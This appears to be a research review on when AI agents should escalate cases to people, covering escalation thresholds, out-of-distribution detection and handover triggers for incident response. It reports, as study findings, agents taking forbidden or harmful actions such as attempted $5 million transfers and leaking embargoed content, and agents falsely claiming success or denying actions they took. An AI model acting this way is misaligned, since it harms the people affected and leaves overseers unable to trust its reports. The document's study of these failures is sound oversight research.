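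Fang and colleagues prove that even when novel inputs are never identical to familiar ones, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the problem extends beyond such networks. Without further assumptions, a finite set of familiar examples isn't enough to determine where the familiar region ends, because a novel input may lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one.

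They also prove that detection becomes learnable if every novel input is at least some known distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector can use the nearest-neighbor score with *k* = 1, accepting any input closer than τ to a training example and flagging everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms disappear as the familiar data grow. However, the amount of data it needs has a fixed limit only if the familiar region is limited in size.

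These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, but they don't rule out a good detector for a particular service. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different methods for different settings.

When a new cause produces exactly the same evidence as an old one, though, the limit applies in full, and combining several detectors doesn't help. The system needs more evidence, such as the amount of free disk space. A test on the stream of incidents may also help if the new cause makes the alert more frequent.

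### Which new events are detectable today

How well current methods work depends mainly on how the new event appears in the data:

| How the event appears | Example | Detectable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Very different from past inputs | A sensor reading far outside its usual range | Usually, from a single case |
| Similar to known cases, with some differences | A crash with a slightly unusual pattern of log messages | Often, but with many misses and false alarms |
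| Same as a known cause, but more frequent | An exploit that crashes servers again and again | Only after enough cases |
| Same as a known cause, at the usual frequency | A single crash caused by an exploit | Not without more evidence |

Simple rules can catch many events of the first kind. For example, a program with a list of known error codes can flag a new one without a learned score. The estimate for similar events is the least certain, because it comes mostly from photographs, whereas incident records are mostly text, counts and codes.

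The evidence on language models is also thin. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of Llama models which found that further training on familiar data can make them better at detecting unfamiliar text. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 86.7 on familiar images but 74.9 and 58.9 on two sets of unfamiliar ones. However, this benchmark measures whether answers are right, and a model can answer wrongly even when it recognizes that an image is unusual.

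It is also hard to say what is new to a language model, because its training text covers so much. For incident response, it is more practical to ask whether an event is new to the organization, which a detector can check by comparing the event with the organization's archive. The model must then act on the detector's warning, but recent models don't reliably withhold a diagnosis even when the case itself gives them reason to. In the accident investigations, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash made premature diagnoses.

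## When is it worth handing a case to a person?

Handing a case to a person can prevent a serious mistake, but it also creates work that the system was meant to save. It is worth doing when the expected harm of leaving the case to the system outweighs that work. That harm depends on the system's real chance of being right, which is very hard to know in a novel event.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a handover costs c_l, mostly in staff time and delay, and that a wrong action costs c_w. A correct action costs nothing. If the system has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)c_w. Handing over is cheaper when c_l is less than this, which means when

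p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a handover costs 50 and a wrong action costs 1,000, the threshold is 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%. A system that is right 97% of the time should act, because its expected cost is 30.

Now suppose the system reports 97% confidence but is right only 60% of the time in cases like this one. It still acts, and the expected cost is 400 instead of 50.

With these figures, an unnecessary handover wastes at most 50, while missing a necessary one can waste up to 950. So it's better for a system to be somewhat underconfident than overconfident.

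Even a few novel incidents can change the decision to hand cases to a person. Suppose the system is right in 97% of the familiar cases where it reports 97% confidence, but always wrong in novel cases with the same score. If more than about 2% of the cases with that score are novel, its overall accuracy on them drops below 95%, and handing them all to a person becomes better than letting the system act on them all.

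A system should act alone only if its chance of being right is above a threshold, which depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to a handover. If a mistake is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. Showing that a system is probably that accurate takes about 3,000 independent cases without an error. So the more harmful a mistake would be, the harder it is to check that the system is accurate enough to act alone.

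### Chow's rule

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, then looked for the system with the best expected result. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described how the error rate changes as the machine rejects more characters.

A system can follow this rule with a rough estimate of the probability, unless the estimate is near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

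But Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a system that is overconfident about full disks could require 99% confidence for that diagnosis and 95% for others. Engineers can set such thresholds only for causes they have seen often enough to measure the system's overconfidence.

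### When the person may be wrong too

The cost rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the person is right with probability q, a handover has an expected cost of c_l + (1 − q)c_w, and the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one, but the arithmetic is the same when the work goes to a person.

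Suppose a handover costs 50 and a wrong action costs 1,000. If the person is always right, the system should act alone only when it is more than 95% sure. If the person is right 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 85%. If the person and the system are both right 60% of the time, acting costs 400 on average and handing over costs 450, because the handover adds 50 without improving the decision.

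Shaikh also includes the option of working longer before deciding, because more evidence may make a handover unnecessary. Suppose a system is 60% sure of a diagnosis, a handover costs 50, the person is always right, and a safe check that costs 5 would settle whether the diagnosis is correct. There is a 40% chance that the system will still need a handover after the check, so the expected cost of checking first is 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 25, half the cost of an immediate handover. Real checks are often less conclusive, and waiting can make an emergency worse.

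### Setting an error rate instead of costs

It can be hard to quantify the harm a mistake would cause. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage. Their method lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of estimating that harm.

A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise gives no answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To set the cutoff, the method sorts a sample of labeled cases by confidence and searches for a cutoff that lets the classifier answer as many as possible while keeping an upper limit on the true selective risk below a target. Using an upper limit allows for luck in the sample.

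The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses it only to rank cases. If the ranking is poor, the classifier has to decline more cases to meet the same target.

With a target error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The method was designed to keep the chance of exceeding a target to at most one in 1,000.

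A system with a low average error rate can still make some decisions that are much riskier. When the target error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the classifier answered another 17.4% of the images and got about 23% of these additional images wrong. If a mistake cost 1,000 and a handover 50, acting on those answers would cost an average of about 230 per image, so a person should have handled them even though the overall error rate was below 5%.

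### Learning where the person is stronger

A selective classifier considers only its own weaknesses. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the person is likely to do on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if the aim is simply to make as few errors as possible, the system should defer when

max P(y|x) ≤ P(the expert is right|x).

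The left side is the probability of the system's best answer. A system that is 70% sure should keep a case if the expert is right 60% of the time on such cases, but hand it over if the expert is right 90% of the time. The expert may also have information that the system lacks, such as what a patient looks like. If handovers have a cost, the designer can subtract c_l/c_w from the right side, as in Shaikh's formula.

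Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the classifier's possible outputs and train it on past cases that include the expert's decisions. The training rewards the classifier for giving the right answer and for deferring when the expert was right, so the classifier can specialize in cases that the expert finds difficult.

In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, a classifier handled about half of the images by itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and passed the rest to a simulated expert based on people's answers. The expert alone was right about 95.2% of the time and the combined system 96.3%, so the main benefit was less work for the expert.

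### A robot that asks for help

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave has a problem if there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a planner built for such situations. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

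KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are several, it asks a person to choose. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and the model scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. Both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks a person which bowl to use.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, which is related to the conformal p-values used in novelty detection. The researchers ran the model on 400 scenarios with known answers and set the cutoff so that the correct option would reach it in at least a chosen share of scenarios, such as 85%. If the correct option is on the list and the person picks it, the robot gets the right instruction.

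In one test, a robot arm that could ask for help sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. Over 50 trials, with a target of 75%, its plans were right 76% of the time and it completed 74% of the tasks. A version that never asked for help completed 38%. But the robot asked often, at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even with a weaker model. GPT-3.5 tended to pick certain answer letters, whatever the options were. In kitchen tasks, KnowNo still met its 85% success target with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with the stronger model.

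### Which guarantees lapse in a novel event

All three methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used to set them up. This is a stronger form of the exchangeability that conformal p-values require. A novel event breaks the assumption in a different way for each method:

| Method | What it guarantees for similar cases | What can happen in a novel event |
|---|---|---|
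| Geifman and El-Yaniv's cutoff | The error rate among answered cases is very likely to stay below the target | The system is confident and wrong, so it answers |
| Mozannar and Sontag's training | With enough data and a flexible enough model, it finds the best division of work | There are no records of how well the system or the expert does |
| KnowNo | The robot completes at least the target share of tasks | The right action falls below the cutoff, and a single wrong one is left |

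KnowNo's guarantee also requires the robot to perceive its surroundings correctly, carry out its chosen actions and get accurate help. If a camera misses the metal bowl, the robot may have no reason to ask for help.

Even when the assumption holds, these guarantees, like calibration, apply only on average. A system can therefore meet its target and still be wrong about every novel case if such cases are rare.

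The cost rule still holds in a novel event because it only compares expected costs, but the probability it uses may be badly wrong.

### How language models decide

A language model can also decide whether to hand over a case. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on four main tasks, such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the model also received an accuracy figure for similar cases, such as 91%.

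The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models, so those two would usually escalate even with perfect accuracy. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a much higher threshold (91%), but the smaller of two Qwen models had a lower threshold than the larger one (56% versus 81%).

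None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic instructions didn't state any costs. But a company that replaced one model with another could get a very different number of handovers without changing its policy.

The researchers estimated each model's implied confidence in its own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure and measuring how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalates 30% of the time both without a figure and when told that its accuracy is 90%, it is behaving as if it were 90% accurate. By this indirect measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%.

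Averages again hid large errors. Overall, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were 80% accurate, and its true accuracy was 78%. But its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often the models made the cheaper choice:

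| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much without the other. More reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less often, so it acted in too many cases.

### The number nobody can supply

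Training worked better than instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to use the accuracy figure to calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from escalating. The model then chose correctly between the two almost every time, including on a movie-recommendation task that was not in its training examples.

When the model wasn't given the accuracy figure, it was right about 84% of the time on the two tasks the researchers checked. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

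Even the 84% overstates how well the model did, because many of the test questions had extreme penalties. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads to a handover. When a mistake was four times as bad, the choice depended on the invented number, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

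Nobody can give the model the accuracy figure it needs for a novel event, because that figure would have to come from records of similar cases, and none exist. A figure from the closest familiar cases would be worse than none if it led the model to act with unjustified confidence.

If the system could recognize that an event was new, a rough estimate of its success rate on such events would often be enough to decide whether to call a person. The agents in the SREGym test fully handled only 15% to 28% of new kinds of failure. Those numbers are uncertain, but they are so far below a 95% threshold that the decision would be easy. Recognizing that the event is new is harder, which is a reason to use some triggers for calling a person that don't depend on the system's confidence.

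### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent can also discover a reason to stop after it has started work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse it or ask a question.

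Each pair has one task the agent should complete and one where it should stop, and the agent passes only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Each model ran each task only once, and newer models have come out since.

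Among failed runs where the problem emerged during the work, 74% had already received the evidence and continued anyway. Contradictory evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28% of pairs passed. This is worrying for incident response, because evidence that doesn't fit the usual diagnosis may be the only sign that an event is new.

The models also were not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Under the cost rule, an irreversible action should usually require much higher confidence than a report. Stating the costs helped in the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, so designers shouldn't assume that a model will infer them.

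The order of the steps can matter as much as the final decision. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed it hadn't. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask for help, so a person who is supposed to take over might not realize that the agent has stopped.

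### How often models guess

Some leading models are much more likely than others to decline a question instead of answering it wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model answers correctly and is the share of the rest that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a month later in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

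A model that guesses often may still answer more questions correctly. These rates and the models' overall scores on the test imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

If a wrong answer cost 1,000 and an expert charged 50 for each question the model declined, the average cost per question would be about 182 for Opus 5.5 and 64 for Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Gemini knew less. Sending every question to the expert would cost only 50 per question, so at these prices neither model should decide by itself which questions to answer.

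A test's scoring can encourage guessing. If only correct answers count, a wrong guess doesn't lower a model's score. The main score on this test subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a guess raises the score on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is still far below the 95% needed in the example. In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

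## What should trigger a handover when the system's confidence is unreliable?

A system that misjudges its own accuracy can still hand over the right cases if the decision depends on something it can't easily misjudge, such as whether a repair worked. A trigger is a condition that causes a handover, however confident the system is. Eight triggers don't rely on the system's opinion of itself, and each catches different kinds of new event:

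| Trigger | New events it can catch | New events it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction | The usual fix doesn't work | The usual fix hides the symptoms | Built into agents, not tested separately |
| Repeated failed repairs | Several familiar fixes don't work | The first fix seems to work, or does serious damage | Mixed |
| Unexplained evidence | The event leaves an unusual trace | The evidence matches a known fault | Indirect |
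| Failed recovery check | Users are still affected | The check doesn't measure the damage | Tested on deployments |
| Disagreement between diagnosers | At least one diagnoser interprets the event differently | All diagnosers make the same mistake | Tested on exam questions |
| Irreversible or wide action | Any event, if the response is dangerous | Waiting or small steps do the harm | Tested as part of a repair agent |
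| Same oddity in many units | The units share a cause, such as an attack | The case is isolated | Proposal |
| Known change in the surroundings | A recorded change caused the event | Nobody recorded the change | Built into one agent, not measured |

Most of the tests measured whether a check helped an agent finish more work or whether a score picked out wrong answers, not how reliably a trigger passes new kinds of incident to a person. Company reports don't provide that evidence either. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, notes that every report of such agents in production comes from the operator that built the agent, and that none has been independently replicated.

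### When a repair doesn't work

A playbook can include a prediction of what each step should change, by how much and by when. A program compares the prediction with the measurements and stops the system if they don't match.

Some planning software checks whether its actions had the expected results. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), each action's definition includes the values that certain variables should have afterward, and a monitor checks them. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot planner that expects two glued blocks to rise together stops and reconsiders its plan if they separate. Both designs let the software try again after a failed check. Calling a person at that point would extend these designs, and neither paper tested it.

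The deadline must allow for slow recoveries, because a queue can take minutes to drain after a correct repair. An agent that keeps making changes during that time may also spoil the repair. Fu and colleagues found that agents that had made every necessary change passed 70% of the time if they then left the system alone and 53% if they changed something else. Some of that difference may be because agents keep making changes when a recovery is going badly. But in 38 runs, an agent corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

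Two failed repairs are much stronger evidence of a wrong diagnosis than one, which may be bad luck. Suppose a diagnosis has a 75% chance of being right, and a repair works 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time if it's wrong. After one failure, the chance that the diagnosis is right falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.225), or 40%. After a second, it falls to 13%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so a second failure of the same repair should count for less.

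The evidence from real agents is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. In SREGym, repeated attempts did not reliably indicate a wrong diagnosis. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), rerunning the failed step was enough to fix 16% of the failures.

An error message also doesn't prove that a repair failed. A command can time out after it has taken effect, so repeating it might charge a customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents became more reliable when they checked the state of the outside system before retrying. The system should also count attempts across the whole incident. Otherwise, an agent that changes its diagnosis after every failure will never reach the limit.

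### Evidence that doesn't fit

Some new incidents produce signs that the familiar diagnosis can't explain. The system can list the abnormal signs, record whether the diagnosis explains each one, and hand the case to a person if an unexplained sign comes from the failing component or something that component depends on. In SREGym's failing-disk problem, this check would have listed the input/output errors as unexplained after an agent blamed an overloaded cache.

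This check resembles the evidence audit for medical diagnoses, which helped models somewhat, but no study has tested it as a handover trigger. Indirect evidence suggests it would find many unsupported diagnoses. Fu and colleagues cite a Cloud-OpsBench result where root-cause accuracy was 76% but the rate of "evidence closure" was only 38%, and they take this as a sign that diagnoses often lack support.

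A separate program should enforce the handover, because an agent may detect a problem and continue anyway. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote that a document was marked confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

The trigger would be useless if it called a person for every harmless anomaly. Limiting it to anomalies in the failing component and its dependencies reduces false alarms, but the trigger will then miss a new fault that starts somewhere nobody thought was connected.

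### Checking recovery independently

Agents often declare success too early, so something other than the agent that made the repair should decide whether service has recovered. Li and colleagues tested this with the Self-Defining Operator, although the task was to deploy 11 applications from source code rather than repair them. In one version, a single agent did the work and decided when it was finished. In the other, a separate "health judge" wrote checks based on a person's description of a healthy application, and the first agent kept working until they all passed. The researchers then tested each application with simulated user traffic:

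| Version | Passed the external test | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4 of 11 | 46 minutes | 6.2 million |
| With separate judge | 11 of 11 | 107 minutes | 21.9 million |

The single agent declared success every time. It sometimes did so before all of an application's services were running.

The version with the judge took about 2.3 times as long as the single agent and used 3.5 times as many tokens, partly because it did work that the single agent had skipped. But the single agent used about 127 minutes and 17 million tokens per working deployment, and by that measure the version with the judge was faster and used only about 30% more tokens. The judge's checks focused on the same kind of user traffic as the final test, which may have made a perfect score easier to get. The judge also sent failures back to the agent, so to make this a handover trigger,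 a designer would add a time limit after which a failed check calls a person.

Results from live repairs suggest that the check should test whether a repair lasts, as well as whether the service has recovered. Of the 1,948 failed runs that Fu and colleagues analyzed, 756 involved an agent that declared success while the service was still outside its normal range. In 782, the repair was in place at first but did not survive a restart or a recurrence of the fault's trigger. Some runs had both problems. Checking the service only once would miss many of the second group. The researchers measured three minutes of live traffic, then restarted the affected service or repeated the trigger. A company would have to be careful about doing that to a system its customers are using.

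The check also has to use more than summary indicators. *InfraBench* (2026) recreates an incident at a university computing center, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry. Some agents saw that the server's status was "approved" and stopped, although the old security record was still there. Others fixed the record but cut off another server. A check that can't collect data should count as failed. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly proposes that operators monitor whether an agent is still receiving evidence as well as whether it is running.

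Someone also has to be responsible for acting on a failed check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents building a sepsis-triage tool made choices that were less safe than a single agent's, even when every member had to report safety concerns to a manager. The most reliable remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to fix problems anywhere.

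### When diagnosers disagree

A second diagnoser can reveal a mistake that the first one makes with complete confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one language model answer a question and then measure how surprising another model finds the answer. If the second model gives the answer's *T* tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is

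exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T).

The surprise score is 2 if every token had a probability of 50%, and 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. A high score suggests an error. The second model doesn't have to write anything.

On a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 at detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much larger than the first. When one model with about 7 billion parameters checked another of similar size, the AUROC was 0.90, while the answering model's own uncertainty was no better than chance. On some trivia questions, however, a model's own uncertainty worked better than the second model's surprise. All the models were small by current standards.

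The method fails when both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

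Suppose a system hands over to a person whenever two diagnosers disagree. Each diagnoser is wrong in 20% of cases, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the system will miss 30% of the first diagnoser's errors. It will also hand over needlessly in the 10% of all cases where only the second is wrong.

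Majority voting is a poor substitute for a reliable confidence score. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one model correctly dissented in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong. Calling a person after any dissent would catch those errors, but it would probably also cause a great many needless handovers.

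Comparing diagnosers that differ in more than their training would make sense for incident response. A short program that reads a disk's health report can contradict a language model that has only seen application logs. Nobody has yet shown how much such comparisons help with new kinds of failure.

### Actions that are hard to undo

A system can also call a person based on the action it is about to take. This limits the damage when the system fails to recognize a new event, although it doesn't help detect one.

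Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe the design behind one of the agents in SREGym. Before each repair, the agent records the state of the system and calculates how severe the problem is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights set how much each item counts. The agent may run up to 20 commands, and then it calculates the severity again. If the severity has risen, the agent undoes everything. A repair that takes the severity from 12 to 18 and then down to 9 stays in place, while one that takes it from 15 to 30 does not.

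To make this possible, the agent refuses any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The whole agent repaired at least 1.5 times as many test problems as earlier agents, though the tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the agent's ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

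The rule only prevents a repair from making things measurably worse. A restart that leaves the error rate unchanged would pass, so a prediction is a stronger test. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes that agents should repair recoverable mistakes themselves but abort, restart or escalate after an unrecoverable one. Calling a person before the unrecoverable step would be safer still.

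Even a correct diagnosis is not enough to justify such a step. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. The software that carries out actions should also enforce the limit, because the system may not follow instructions. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

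A reversible action can still need approval if it affects many machines or customers. Restarting one server may cause a few requests to fail, while restarting all of them at once can take down the service. An agent could try a repair on one machine, check whether it worked as predicted, and call a person before repairing the rest.

### Signs from other machines and recent changes

The same odd reading on many machines suggests a shared cause, though a single one may mean nothing. Suppose each of 1,000 machines produces an odd reading about once every 100 days, for unrelated reasons. That averages about 0.4 readings an hour across all the machines. Six or more in one hour would happen by chance only about once every 22 years, so a handover trigger set at six would rarely fire without a common cause.

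Such a trigger could catch an attack or a defective update even if each machine's own diagnosis looked convincing. But the shared cause may be harmless, such as an update that rewords a log message. The trigger is a proposal that has not been tested directly, though it relies on the same principle as the statistical tests for changes across groups of cases.

A change engineers already know about is another warning sign. Li and colleagues' system compares each new version of an application with the old one and marks a stored playbook for review if the new version removes or renames something the playbook refers to. The researchers didn't measure how many mistakes this prevented. The comparison would also miss a component that behaves differently but keeps its name.

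Changes to the system's surroundings are too frequent to call a person for each one. A more practical rule is to require an extra check before the system uses a playbook affected by a change, and to hand over to a person if the check fails. A change to the system's own language model should count too, since models differ greatly in how readily they escalate. A recent change can also mislead, because it makes a software bug look like the obvious cause of the next incident.

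### A worked handover

In this invented incident, an online shop releases a new version of its order service in the afternoon. That night, the disk that stores its order database begins to fail.

| Time | What happens | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Failed orders rise from 0.2% to 4%, and the order service keeps crashing. | None |
| 2:02 | The system blames a bug in the new version, with 93% confidence. The database log also contains a few disk read errors. | Unexplained evidence |
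| 2:03 | The system restarts the order service and predicts an error rate below 1% by 2:08. | None, since a restart is low-risk |
| 2:08 | The error rate is still 4%. | First failed prediction |
| 2:09 | The system confirms that the restart took place, then returns to the previous version. It predicts an error rate below 1% by 2:14. | None, since it can reinstall the new version |
| 2:14 | The error rate is still 4%. | Second failed repair |
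| 2:15 | The next playbook would delete the database files and restore last night's backup. The system calls an engineer instead. | Irreversible action |

The handover message lists both repairs, along with what the system predicted and what happened. It also includes the disk errors and the step the system has withheld. While it waits, the system copies the day's orders to another machine, which is useful whichever diagnosis is right.

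The engineer sees the disk errors, reads the drive's health report and moves the database to a healthy machine. If the system had continued, it would have deleted a day of orders and restored the backup onto the same failing disk.

The second failed repair would have caused the handover even if the next step had been harmless. The system could also have called someone at 2:02, when it first detected the disk errors, and saved 13 minutes. Whether that would be a good policy depends on how often such errors are harmless.

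### Setting limits from costs

The cost rule can determine how many repair attempts to allow. Suppose a handover costs 50 and each attempt costs 15 in extra downtime, whether or not it works. If an attempt works with probability *s*, trying it first costs 15 + (1 − *s*) × 50 on average, which is less than 50 when *s* is above 30%.

With the success rates from the earlier example, the first attempt has a 62.5% chance of working, the second 38%, and the third 19%. The system should therefore make two attempts and then call a person. If a wrong diagnosis still led to a working repair 30% of the time, a third attempt would also be worthwhile. An organization needs its own repair records to set this limit, but those records may be a poor guide to new events.

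Destructive steps need a different limit. If deleting the wrong data costs 5,000, the system should be at least 99% sure before acting alone. Its confidence is too unreliable to establish that, so it is simpler to require a person every time.

Combining triggers involves a tradeoff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents need a person, and three triggers each catch 60% of those and go off needlessly in 5% of the others. If the triggers are independent, the system can call a person when any one of them goes off or wait until at least two do. A needless handover costs 50. The table shows the total cost if a missed handover costs either 1,000 or 100 more than a timely one:

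| | Any one trigger | At least two triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed handovers | 6 | 35 |
| Needless handovers | 128 | 7 |
| Cost if each miss costs 1,000 | 12,800 | 35,500 |
| Cost if each miss costs 100 | 7,100 | 3,800 |

When misses are expensive, any one trigger should be enough. When they are cheap, it's better to wait for two.

Real triggers are not independent, so a failure in the monitoring system may make both the recovery check and the list of unexplained evidence wrong. A reasonable design would have the system call a person after any one of a second failed repair, a recovery check still failing at its deadline or a destructive step. Disagreement, unexplained evidence and recent changes could each lead the system to run an additional check, and it could call a person when any two occur together. No one has tested this combination of triggers, so an organization should first run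 it without acting on the results and see which cases it would have handed over.

### Measuring missed handovers, needless handovers and delay

Recall (*R*) is the share of necessary handovers that the system makes, and precision (*P*) is the share of its handovers that were necessary. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) applies versions of both to agents that can ask a simulated person for missing information, and combines them in a harmonic mean, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If an agent has three problems and asks 50 questions, but only the three that resolve those problems are relevant, its recall is 100%, its precision is 6% and its harmonic mean is 11%. An agent therefore can't get a good score just by asking about everything.

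The harmonic mean ignores costs, however. In the example with three triggers, calling a person after any one trigger gives a harmonic mean of 58%, while waiting for two gives 76%. But if each miss costs 1,000, waiting for two costs almost three times as much. An organization should report precision and recall separately and use the total cost to choose its limits.

High scores on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers by an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right service. These scores don't show how the agent handles a kind of problem its designers never considered. Testing that would again require withholding whole families of incidents.

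Delay needs its own measure, because a handover can be correct and still come too late. The simplest measure is the time between the first evidence that should have caused a handover and the moment a person receives the case. In the worked example, this was 13 minutes if the disk errors alone justified a handover, and one minute if nothing did until the second repair failed. Another useful measure is the number of risky actions the system took in that time. Reaching a limit on total time should also cause a handover, since 325 of the runs by Fu and colleagues reached the time or step limit before the agent declared that it was done.

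*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, suggests that delaying a handover can hurt customer service. Chats that staff took over from the software got lower customer ratings than chats that people handled from the start. The drop was smaller when staff stepped in before the software asked them to than when it called them after detecting frustration. Frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

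Missed handovers are the hardest to count because the system has closed those cases as solved, so someone has to review a random sample of closed cases. If a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 such cases and finds that three needed a person, the best estimate is 30 missed handovers, but the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 85. The reviewer should look at the original evidence, since the system's summary may leave out details that didn't fit its diagnosis.

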